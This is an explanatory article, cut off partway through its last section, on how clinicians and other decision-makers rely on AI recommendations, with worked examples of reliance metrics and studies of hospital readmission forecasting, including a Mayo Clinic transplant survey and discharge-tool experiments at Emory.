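# Human reliance on AI recommendations in decision-making, with cases from hospital readmission and public resource allocation

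## What it means to rely on a recommendation, and how it is measured

Many AI systems in hospitals and public agencies produce a prediction, a score or a proposed action, and a person who has seen this recommendation makes the final decision. Researchers who study human reliance on AI examine how far people follow these recommendations, what makes them follow or reject them, and whether their decisions improve. The field draws on psychology, economics and computer science, and takes some of its methods from older experiments on how people use advice from one another.

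A doctor about to send a patient home might estimate a 20% chance of readmission, an unplanned return to hospital that is usually counted within 30 days of discharge. She then sees a risk score of 40%. The hospital wants to avoid a readmission, and she can discharge the patient as planned, keep the patient in hospital for another day, or book one of the few available nurse visits. The score may be better or worse than her own estimate, and she has to decide how much to let it influence her.

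### Why a person keeps the final say

One objection to letting the hospital's software book nurse visits on its own is that if things go wrong, the family will want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Another is that a doctor may have private information about the case that the AI lacks, such as that the patient's daughter moved in last week and nobody has recorded it. A doctor who uses such information well could, together with the software, do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give human control and complementarity as the usual motives for having a person decide with AI advice, but add that many human-AI teams have done worse than the AI alone.

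*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires that people who oversee a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article does not require a human to take every decision afresh. For remote biometric identification alone, it requires that two competent people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

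Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Annex I). Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A law paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also questions how much the awareness rule can achieve, since the rule concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A doctor who knows about automation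 bias but has only four minutes per patient may still lack the time to check a recommendation.

In the United States, reliance is part of a legal test. Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in 2016, and the FDA's final guidance from January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which functions qualify. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat an individual patient. Whether doctors rely primarily on it in practice is a separate, empirical question that requires measuring reliance.

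### Reliance is not trust

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel about a system. Reliance is a behaviour, namely the degree to which a person's final decision follows the recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that either can occur without the other. A doctor may think poorly of a risk score but follow it because hospital policy leaves her little choice. She may also report great trust in a score that has so far agreed with her, without checking whether it was right. Rising trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about people's decisions.

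### First estimate, advice, final estimate

To see what a recommendation changed, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The standard solution is the judge-advisor design, for which Raees and Papangelis cite a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. The participant, as judge, studies a case and records a first estimate, then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final one, which may be unchanged. In the studies relevant here, the advisor is an AI system or a researcher's imitation of one.

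The alternative is to show the case and the recommendation together. This is often closer to practice on a hospital ward, where the score may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the record, but it leaves no first estimate to compare with the final one. In the judge-advisor design, however, people may be slower to give up an answer they have just committed to. Fogliato and colleagues tried both arrangements with participants who predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups, so the arrangements may differ more than the raw figures indicate.

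For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the doctor starts at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 25%, the weight she gave the advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she did not change her estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would mean dividing by zero for anyone who ignored the advice.

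The formula can give undefined or misleading values in ordinary situations. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the advice may have made the doctor more confident. When the two are close, small changes can produce absurd values: a doctor who starts at 20%, sees 21% and ends at 25% has a weight of 5. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can also reflect real behavior. If the advice is 40%, a doctor who moves from 20% to 45% has overshot it (1.25), and one who moves from 20% to 15% has moved away from it (−0.25). The researcher must choose whether to trim, drop or keep such values, and the choice affects the average. The average can also hide differences between people, since 0.5 may describe a group in which everybody went halfway or one in which half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it.

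A more basic limit is that the weight doesn't measure whether the advice was right. A weight of 1 gives an excellent estimate if the patient's true risk was 40% and a harmful one if it was 10%. There is also no single correct weight. If the doctor's and the AI's estimates are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the doctor's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The best weight is therefore 0.5 if they are equally precise, and 0.75 if the AI's error variance is a third of the doctor's. Researchers can't call a low measured weight a mistake without knowing something about how accurate the doctor and the AI each are.

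### When the answer is yes or no

Many decisions are not numerical. The doctor either books the nurse visit or doesn't, and hindsight shows, at least roughly, whether the patient was going to return. For such decisions, researchers sort cases by whether the person or the AI was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues with four outcomes, all for cases where the person's first judgment and the advice disagree.

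| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgment | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Two ratios measure it, and both would ideally be 1. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first judgment was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first judgment when it was right and the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 60 patients. The AI is right about 40 of them,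 and the doctor switches to its advice for 24 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. She is right about the other 20 and keeps her first judgment for 15, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75.

The scheme leaves out cases in which the first judgment and the advice agree, because these cases don't show whether the doctor relied on the advice. If she already meant to send the patient home and the score is low, her final decision matches the recommendation whether or not she looked at it. Such matches can be common by chance alone. Suppose the doctor and the AI are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68% without seeing each other's answers. If she then sees the recommendations and her final decisions match them in 75% of cases, she has switched in only 7%. She disagreed at first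 in 32% of cases, so she gave way in about a fifth of the disagreements.

Not every study follows this practice. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person counts as over-relying if their first judgment was wrong, they receive wrong advice and they stay wrong. Under the scheme in the table, this case gives no evidence about reliance, because the person would have made the same mistake alone.

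### How good the overrides have to be

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the doctor follows and *r* the share of wrong advice that she rejects. Since there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, and her accuracy with the AI's help is

joint accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2*r*

If the doctor always follows the AI (*a* = 1, *r* = 0), she is right in 80% of cases. If she follows only 90% of its right advice (*a* = 0.9), that advice makes her right in 72% of cases, and she has to reject more than 40% of its wrong advice (*r* > 0.4) to do better than 80%. Overriding the AI improves her accuracy only if she rejects wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. A doctor who rejects 10% of recommendations at random is right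 in 74% of cases.

The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a doctor to improve on it, and the difficulty rises steeply. An AI that is right in 95% of cases gives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so a doctor who rejects a tenth of the right ones cannot beat it even if she catches every error. Complementarity also requires the doctor to be more accurate with the AI than she would be alone. If she would be right in 85% of cases by herself, their joint accuracy must exceed 85%, even if the AI alone is right in only 80%.

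How often a person follows the AI overall thus leaves accuracy wide open. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, worked this out for an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows two thirds of its recommendations. If the person rejects exactly the wrong ones, accuracy is 100%. If every rejected recommendation was right, accuracy is 33.3%. At 90% reliance the range narrows to between 56.7% and 76.7%. (The paper prints 43.3% and 77.7%, which does not follow from its own definitions.)

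### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues point out that the standard definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, and that she follows 90% of its right recommendations (*a* = 0.9) and rejects 20% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.2). The joint accuracy formula then gives 76%. Since she would have done better by always following the AI, she seems to rely on it too little. But of the 24 errors per 100 cases, 16 come from following wrong advice and only 8 from rejecting right advice, which suggests she relies on it too much. Hindsight also complicates the diagnosis, because a recommendation can turn out wrong for one patient even though following it was sensible given what anybody knew at the time.

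Their alternative comes from statistical decision theory. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI and the person's own first judgment differ. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both judgments, knows how likely each is to be right on that sort of case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Over-reliance is a level above that, and under-reliance is a level below it. Unlike the four outcomes, which describe single decisions, these terms describe a whole series of decisions.

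They use this to split the shortfall between actual and ideal performance into two parts. Reliance loss is the part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and it would remain even if the person chose as well as possible which recommendations to follow. Discrimination loss is the remainder, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases at that same level of reliance.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A doctor and an AI disagree on 100 patients. Sixty have long hospital records, and on these the AI is right 80% of the time. The other forty have had a recent change in circumstances at home, and on these the doctor is right 70% of the time. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sixty and the doctor on the forty, and gets 48 + 28 = 76 right. Always following the AI would get 60 right, and always following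 the doctor would get 40. The real doctor follows the AI on 70 patients, regardless of group, and gets 54 right. If she had chosen those 70 perfectly, she would have got 72 right. Her reliance loss is therefore 76 − 72 = 4 correct decisions, and her discrimination loss is 72 − 54 = 18. To compare experiments with different payoffs, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two judgments could add over the better one alone, which here is 76 − 60 = 16.

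A hospital could therefore easily apply the wrong remedy. The doctor relies on the AI 70% of the time and the ideal is 60%, so a manager might warn her to be more sceptical. If she cuts back to 60% but still chooses blindly which recommendations to follow, she gets 52 cases right instead of 54. She lacks a way to tell which patients the AI is likely to get wrong.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on the AI. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan on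 spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from using their judgments as well, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity, however people behaved.

The method needs a first judgment for every case, and it treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a doctor who revises an estimate from 20% to 25%. Ideal performance is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. The main analysis then assumes the ideal decision-maker knows how each observed case turned out, which no real person could know, so it overstates the room for improvement. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

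### What studies measure, and on whom

Researchers have not agreed on a common measure. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025. In twenty, participants gave an answer, received advice and then could revise their answer. Four experiments, some of which also used that procedure, showed the advice from the start. The measures varied much more than the procedures.

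| Measure | What it captures | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Share of final decisions that are right | 16 |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switching to right advice after a wrong first answer | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Keeping a right first answer against wrong advice | 9 |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | 8 |
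| Switch fraction | Disagreements that end in a switch to the advice | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final decisions among disagreements | 5 |
| Weight of advice | Movement from first estimate towards advice | 1 |

Two papers could report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour because they define the term differently. The review's appendix defines it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. The doctor with 60 disagreements gave up a right answer 5 times, so her rate is 8%. Dividing by only the 20 cases in which she was right and the score was wrong, as relative self-reliance does, gives 25%.

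Almost none of the studies in the review used the weight of advice, partly because of how the review selected them. It excluded experiments that measured only how far people followed advice, without considering whether the advice was right, and the weight of advice can measure only this. Also, most of the included tasks involved choosing between categories, where the formula has little use.

The choice of participants is a larger problem for drawing conclusions about hospitals or welfare offices. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people or crowd workers, who are recruited online for small payments, and the studies averaged about 309 participants. They judged hotel reviews, identified birds, solved mazes or assessed loan applications, and in many of the studies the task was unrelated to anything they knew about. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Most looked at one-off encounters, whereas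 a doctor sees the same risk score every working day and has time to learn its patterns or stop noticing it. One of the few exceptions is a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, which is also the only one of the 22 to use the weight of advice.

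## Transplant clinicians revising their readmission forecasts

The weight a readmission score deserves depends on its accuracy, and readmission is hard to predict. Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had been ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who wasn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the patients, so a doctor who overstates every patient's risk by half has the same AUC as one who ranks the patients identically and estimates their risks correctly.

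### Clinicians and scores on the same patients

In 2011 a team led by Nazima Allaudeen asked doctors, nurses and case managers at a San Francisco hospital how likely each of 159 older patients was to return within 30 days. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 for case managers to 0.59 for interns, and a standard risk tool scored 0.56. Allaudeen said in the Today's Hospitalist article *Think you can predict readmissions* that doctors' judgment did no better than flipping a coin.

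Clinicians did better in later studies. Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, compared clinicians' predictions with the LACE index, a widely used score based on length of stay, acuity of the admission, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Across 359 patients leaving a general medicine ward, attending physicians (the senior doctors) reached an AUC of 0.689, residents 0.641, nurses 0.628 and LACE 0.620. Only 78 of the patients were readmitted, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.603 to 0.776 for attendings and 0.521 to 0.718 for LACE, and none of the clinician groups differed significantly from the index. The attendings' estimates were also too high, averaging about 35% when 22% of patients returned. Adding LACE to a clinician's estimate significantly improved the prediction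 only for residents, although the estimated effect was almost the same size in all three groups.

In *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) expected doctors to predict readmission better than a model that used only the medical record, because doctors at the bedside know things the record leaves out. At Parkland Hospital in Dallas, 106 clinicians, nearly all of them physicians, rated the readmission risk for 1,183 hospital stays on a five-point scale. They gave their ratings on the day of discharge, without seeing the model's prediction. The clinicians and the model both scored 0.66.

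The clinicians missed more readmissions than the model but raised fewer false alarms. By the study's cut-offs, the clinicians rated about 305 stays as high risk and caught 108 of the 246 readmissions, while the model rated about 665 as high risk and caught 185. Much of this difference comes from where the researchers set the cut-offs, since the model's top two risk groups included more than half of the stays and clinicians seldom used the top two points of their scale. A hospital that can provide nurse visits for a quarter of its patients could use the clinicians' list as it is but would have to shorten the model's.

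A formula that combined both predictions reached 0.70. Nguyen and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same patients, which inflates the score slightly, but the improvement suggests that the clinicians and the model used partly different information. It doesn't show that the clinicians would have used the model's advice well, because they never received it.

When clinicians named a social, mental health or substance abuse problem as the likeliest reason for a return, the model ranked patients slightly better than they did, although the researchers had expected the clinicians' private information to help there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be too optimistic about their own patients, and that medical training has paid little attention to social causes of readmission. The combined formula still did best for these patients, at 0.74, so the clinicians' ratings added some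 useful information. Other staff may know more. Flaks-Manov (2021), in *Identification of patients at risk for 30-day readmission*, surveyed nurses and physicians about 371 patients aged 65 or over in three Israeli hospitals, and found that the nurses' assessments improved a records-based score more than the physicians' did.

### What current models can do

Models have improved since the LACE index. A review of 41 articles, cited in *Incorporating clinical and demographic data into the Elixhauser Comorbidity Model*, found AUCs between 0.52 and 0.90, with an average of 0.74 for machine learning and 0.71 for traditional regression. *Comparative Evaluation of Binary Classification and Survival Analysis Approaches* reports AUCs of 0.757 for a machine-learning model and 0.640 for LACE+, an extended version of the index, on 504,654 admissions at 19 American sites between 2017 and 2024. But *Performance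 of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* found that machine learning did no better than ordinary regression in an Australian hospital, and that regression was only marginally better than LACE.

A different kind of model comes from Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, trained a model to predict the next event in a patient's record. To forecast readmission, the model generates possible continuations of the record and uses the share that contain a return to hospital as the estimated risk. It generally matches or outperforms the version released in February 2026 on tasks both can do, including predicting 30-day readmission.

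Large language models still performed worse than such systems in the available comparisons. *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, used short written cases based on 404 patient records to compare forecasts of emergency visits and unplanned admissions within 30 days. A model trained on health records scored 0.79, the best language models at the time scored 0.74, and 35 physicians together scored 0.65. Individual physicians ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, and three of them beat the records model. Smaller, openly available language models did much worse in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), where every method scored close to 0.50 on readmission.

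A high AUC may also mean that the task was easy. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model for a Taiwanese hospital with an AUC of 0.816, but it relied heavily on a code for planned admissions and discharges. Of the patients with that code, 74% came back within 30 days, many of them presumably for appointments their doctors already knew about. When the researchers removed these patients and refitted the model, the AUC fell to 0.726. Khezrimotlagh (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57 using billing codes, and the outcome was in fact a repeat visit to the emergency department.

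On ordinary wards, clinicians usually score between 0.6 and 0.7 and the better models between 0.75 and 0.8. That gap is big enough for the models' advice to be useful, but a model that scores 0.8 still ranks one pair of patients in five the wrong way round.

### The survey at the Mayo Clinic

Most of these studies only compared clinicians with models. Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, also showed clinicians the model's estimate and let them revise their own. They used records of 1,537 people who received a kidney, liver or heart transplant at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between 2015 and 2018, 23% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. Their model, built with XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. Its AUC averaged 0.840 on patients not used in training. It did far better for livers (0.975) than for kidneys (0.770) or hearts (0.668).

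Twenty-six doctors and 12 advanced practice providers (in the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) took part. Of these 38 experts, 12 worked in transplantation and 26 in endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes. The study included endocrinologists because high blood sugar is common after a transplant. Participants had 17 years of experience on average. The first page of the survey stated how accurate the model was.

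Each expert reviewed up to five patients on a screen that listed the information the model had used. They estimated the chance of readmission in bands of ten percentage points, named the five features that had mattered most to them, and wrote down what they would change in the patient's care if they knew the risk was high and what else might affect that risk. They then saw the model's estimate as an exact percentage and gave a second estimate, but could not change their first. The study used the judge-advisor design, with specialists instead of the usual crowd workers, and collected 125 evaluations of 83 patients.

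The experts' first estimates had an AUC of 55.03%, not far above chance, and their second estimates reached 61.24%. The model alone scored 88.55% on the same sample. Orfanoudaki and colleagues describe the experts' gain as an 11.28% improvement, relative to their first AUC. The absolute gain was about 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 if the experts had copied the model's number every time.

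The experts' first estimates erred in both directions. The paper's percentages imply that 24 of the 125 evaluations were of patients who were readmitted. The expert's estimate was below the model's in 16 of those 24, and above it in 63 of the other 101. The paper reverses these shares, as if two thirds of the patients whom experts rated below the model had been readmitted. By its own figures, the share was 16 of 39, or 41%. After seeing the model's estimate, experts who had reviewed the same patient agreed more, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.126 to 0.348. Some increase was inevitable once both experts had moved towards the same number, whether or not that number was right.

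### From 35% to about 49%

On average, experts moved their estimates 36% of the way to the model's (the mean weight of advice). This average excludes the 14% of evaluations in which the expert's first estimate already matched the model's.

The paper illustrates the survey screen with the case of a 28-year-old woman with a new liver. The expert's first estimate is 31–40% and the model's is 76.51%. Orfanoudaki and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint, and the model's estimate with the midpoint of the band it falls in, so the expert starts at 35% and the advice counts as 75%. A weight of 0.36 on the advice moves the expert's estimate by 0.36 × 40, or about 14 points, to 49%.

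With ten-point bands, moving up one band in this case gives a weight of 25%, two bands 50% and three bands 75%, so no expert could have given an answer with a weight of exactly 36%. That figure is the mean across experts who moved by whole bands and experts who didn't move.

Whether a move from 35% to 49% matters to the patient depends on the risk level at which the hospital acts. If it arranges extra follow-up for everyone above 30%, she gets it on either estimate. If the threshold is 40%, she gets it only because the expert revised the estimate. If the threshold is 60%, she gets it only if the expert moves most of the way to the model's figure.

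### Transplant specialists and endocrinologists

The averages conceal a large difference between the two specialties.

| Group | Evaluations | Mean weight of advice | Experts' AUC before advice | Experts' AUC after advice | Model's AUC on the group's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant specialists | 47 | 54% | 64.82% | 87.68% | 73.93% |
| Endocrinologists | 78 | 26% | 50.87% | 52.22% | 93.73% |
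| All experts | 125 | 36% | 55.03% | 61.24% | 88.55% |

The two groups saw different patients, so the comparison does not establish that the specialists gained more because they gave the model's advice more weight. Specialists received only cases involving the organ they worked with, while endocrinologists received all three kinds. As the last column shows, the model happened to be much more accurate on the endocrinologists' patients, yet they gave its advice half the weight that the specialists did.

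With the model's help, the specialists reached 87.68% accuracy, compared with 64.82% on their own and 73.93% for the model alone on the same patients. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Orfanoudaki and colleagues stress that experts overall remained less accurate than the model even with its advice, but that finding doesn't hold for the specialists.

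The average weight that each group gave the model explains little of either result. If every expert had given the model their group's mean weight in every case, the specialists would have ended with an AUC of about 77% and the endocrinologists with about 70%, assuming that the experts' and the model's estimates have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and that their errors are independent. The specialists did better than that, and the endocrinologists, at 52%, did much worse. On these assumptions, the endocrinologists revised their forecasts far enough toward the model's to gain a good deal but did so in the wrong cases, which is closer to what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss than to simply relying on the model too little. The specialists seem to have known better when to revise theirs.

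The specialists may also have been lucky. By a standard approximation, an AUC near 55% based on 24 evaluations of readmitted patients and 101 of others has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If a fifth of the specialists' 47 evaluations were of readmitted patients, their first AUC depends on only about nine such evaluations and has a margin of around 20 points. Before-and-after comparisons on the same patients are less noisy, but a few lucky revisions could still account for much of the specialists' gain. The experts also contributed several evaluations each and often reviewed the same patients, so the effective sample is smaller than 125. The gap between the experts as a whole and the model is much less likely to be due to chance, and the paper reports it as statistically significant both before and after the advice.

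### Was it algorithm aversion?

Orfanoudaki and colleagues attribute the experts' low weight of advice to algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The term fits as a description, since the experts would have done better by giving the model more weight. As an explanation it is nearly circular, because the main evidence for the aversion is the low weight of advice itself.

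They also report that the AUC rose by as much as 30 percentage points when the weight of advice was above 1 in absolute value, against 8.6% elsewhere, and take this as a sign that less averse experts gained more. But a weight that large means the expert overshot the model's estimate or moved away from it, which is hardly following advice. Such values also arise easily when the expert's first estimate and the model's are only one band apart.

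The survey had no comparison group that saw the same numbers presented as a colleague's opinion, so it cannot show that the experts resisted the model because it was an algorithm. Anchoring on the first answers they had just given could equally explain why they gave the model's numbers little weight.

Given what the experts knew, their doubt about an unfamiliar model was also reasonable. They saw its predictions for only three or four patients, in a survey, and never learned how those patients fared. The screen gave a percentage without reasons. The opening page gave the model's overall accuracy as 84%, but that figure is hard to use for an expert who doesn't know that her own accuracy is 55%. If the expert's and the model's errors are independent and unbiased, giving the model a weight of 0.36 is correct for an expert whose error variance is a little over half the model's. If the experts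 believed they were that accurate, they were wrong, but people can misjudge their own accuracy without disliking algorithms. The paper reports no significant correlation between experts' accuracy and the weight they gave the model, and suggests that the lack of feedback is the reason.

The model's estimates may also have looked odd to the experts, who most often cited a history of diabetes and the average blood sugar level. The model relied more on how widely blood sugar had swung during the stay. An expert who sees a steady average, no diabetes and a predicted risk of 76.51% has some reason to suspect a mistake.

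To make the comparison fair, Orfanoudaki and colleagues gave the experts only the model's data. In a clinic the experts would have met the patient, and several of them mentioned support at home, adherence to medication and social circumstances as missing factors. Their 55% accuracy therefore reflects reading a table of values, and it probably understates what they could do on the ward. But because they had no private information about these patients, they also had less reason to override the model than they would have in practice. Some may have discounted its scores out of a habit that makes sense when they have information the software lacks.

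The survey is good evidence that experienced clinicians can miss most of the benefit of an accurate forecast, but weak evidence about why. The endocrinologists' average revision should have helped them more than it did, so difficulty telling good advice from bad seems at least as plausible an explanation as aversion to the advice.

### The centaur model

If clinicians make poor use of the algorithm, perhaps the algorithm can use their judgment as an input. Orfanoudaki and colleagues call their attempt at this a "centaur", after chess tournaments in which people and computers played on the same team.

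They first fitted a linear regression to the experts' first estimates. It predicts a typical expert's risk estimate from six facts about a patient: age, body mass index, creatinine at discharge, average blood sugar in the last 24 hours, history of diabetes and a longer-term blood sugar measure. Its predictions differed from the experts' actual estimates by about 11 percentage points on average. They then added the regression's prediction for each patient in the training data as another variable and retrained the original algorithm. The average AUC rose from 84.0% to 86.42%. On test patients who had not appeared in the survey, it rose from 81.61% to 83.61%.

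The gain is puzzling because the new variable is only a weighted sum of six values that the algorithm already had, and used alone it predicts readmission poorly, with an AUC below 60%. Orfanoudaki and colleagues hypothesise that human intuition complements the algorithm and that the centaur learns when to use it. A more mundane possibility is that the algorithm, trained on only about 1,150 patients, benefited from being given a combination of variables that it would otherwise have had to find itself. Adding a different weighted sum of the same six values would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. In either case, the centaur is an improved algorithm that runs without a clinician looking at the new patient, so it cannot use what a doctor learns at the bedside.

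A hospital would still have to get its clinicians to follow the centaur's advice. Orfanoudaki and colleagues estimated how well this might work by simulating clinicians who resembled the survey's participants and responded to advice as they had. With the centaur's advice, AUC rose from 55.42% to 73.54% for simulated doctors and from 50.76% to 71.83% for simulated advanced practice providers. The centaur alone scored 83.61% on these patients, so in the simulation, giving people the final say lowered AUC by about 10 points for doctors and 12 for advanced practice providers.

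The financial benefits are simulated too. The calculation assumes that the hospital intervenes whenever the estimated risk exceeds some threshold, and values the policy as

annual value = *p* × $27,000 × (flagged patients who would return) − cost per intervention × (all flagged patients)

where *p* is the chance that an intervention prevents a readmission and $27,000 is the cost of one. The researchers set the cost of an intervention between $2,000 and $4,000 and tried values of 25%, 50% and 75% for *p*. At $3,000 and 50%, the hospital breaks even when 22% of the flagged patients would have returned, which is about the share among all transplant patients. It could then roughly break even by picking patients at random, and any useful ranking produces a profit. At 25%, the required share doubles to 44%. The savings therefore depend heavily on *p*, which nobody measured.

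In an earlier version of the paper, Orfanoudaki and colleagues (2022) estimated the benefit at 26.4% fewer readmissions and savings of up to $770,000 a year for the hospital and up to $67 million for the United States. The later abstract mentions only "significant cost savings", without figures. Another reason for caution is that the experts surveyed answered "nothing" in 40% of cases when asked what they would change in a patient's care if they knew the risk of readmission was high.

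## Discharge decisions in a simulated hospital

The experts in the Mayo Clinic survey forecast readmissions but did not have to act on their forecasts. In two experiments at Emory University in Atlanta, participants had to decide whether to send a surgical patient home today or keep the patient another day. Longer stays can prevent readmissions, but they cost money and occupy beds that other patients need. The economists James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Kurt Schnier and the surgeon John Sweeney built a tool to help with this trade-off, then tested whether medical students and young doctors would use it.

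### A recommendation for every day of the stay

*Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making*, by Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, starts from the records of 3,202 surgical patients at a large teaching hospital. The researchers fitted a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which patients would return within 30 days with the same diagnosis code. The model uses test results and vital signs, how long each measurement was outside its normal range, counts of drugs, scans and transfusions, and census data on the patient's neighbourhood. Its AUC was 0.780 on patients not used to fit it, which is good for a model predicting readmission.

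For each day of a stay, the tool estimates the chance of readmission if the patient left that day and puts an 80% confidence interval around the estimate. It compares both with a target rate, set a tenth below the hospital's past readmission rate for the procedure. If a fifth of patients used to return after some operation, the target is 18%. An invented patient recovering from that operation might produce these outputs:

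| Day | Estimated risk | Upper end of interval | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 27% | Do Not Discharge |
| 8 | 15% | 20% | Physician Judgment |
| 10 | 12% | 16% | Discharge |

On day 6 the estimate is above the 18% target. On day 8 the estimate is below the target but the interval still extends above it, so the tool makes no recommendation. By day 10 the whole interval is below the target. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the true risk is above its upper end, so the tool recommends discharge only when the probability of meeting the target is at least about 90%. The screen also shows charts of the six measurements that matter most for that patient on that day.

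The rule depends on how high the risk is, but not on how much another day in hospital would lower it. A patient whose risk will remain at 25% however long she stays therefore gets "Do Not Discharge" every morning.

The four researchers are the inventors named on a US patent, *Systems and methods for supporting hospital discharge decision making* (2020), whose first claim covers the graph and the discharge rule. The patent belongs to Emory University and Georgia State University's research foundation. The researchers also founded a company after finishing the first experiment, so they have a disclosed interest in the tool's success.

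### Charts, advice and a form to fill in

In the first experiment, 20 residents and 105 fourth-year medical students worked through the charts of 30 real patients on a copy of the hospital's record system. On each simulated day, a participant reviewed three patients and discharged or kept each one. Patients who stayed appeared again the next day with updated charts. A participant earned $5 for every discharged patient who was not readmitted, and each readmission used up one of the 30 discharges allowed. The computer drew readmissions at random, using the probit model's estimate of the risk.

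Each chart opened between one and four days before the tool would first recommend discharge, so that a simple rule such as sending everyone home on day five would not work well. One group saw only the records, and another also saw the tool's estimates and recommendations. For the third group, the recommendation was the default, which participants could accept with one click. To disagree, they had to click "Overrule and Enter Reasons" and complete a form.

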